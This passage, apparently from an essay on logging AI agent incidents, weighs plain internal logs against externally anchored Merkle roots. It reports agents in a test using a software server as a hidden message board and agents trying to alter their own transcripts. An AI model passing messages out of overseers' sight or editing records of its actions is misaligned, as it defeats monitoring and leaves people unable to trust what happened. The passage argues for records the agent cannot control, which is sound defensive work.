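The Hugging Face case offers some support for keeping things simple. On 27 June, before the attack, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity on its research network. Staff traced it to a cybersecurity test and found that the agents were using a software server as a message board, but the on-call team advised that the test didn't need to stop. OpenAI already had the relevant information, so a Merkle root wouldn't have changed the decision.

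Better ordinary logs would also have helped the outside researchers, who needed a time for every action, fewer gaps and a more reliable way to search millions of words. Engineers looking for a fault usually trust their own systems, so a searchable record of approvals and blocked attempts helps them more than proof that nobody has edited it. Plain logs are easier to correct and delete, and they work on the isolated networks Sahu has in mind.

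But an internal log is only as reliable as the people and software that can change it. The agents in July looked for ways to alter their own transcripts, so even a company that wanted to keep an honest record could have lost it. A root anchored after an incident can't show whether the log was changed before the anchoring.

Sending out a root costs little, and a firm that doesn't want to use a blockchain could email one to its insurer every hour. A firm with a small budget should probably start by using software the agent can't control to record approvals and blocked attempts, and then send the roots of that log to someone outside the firm.
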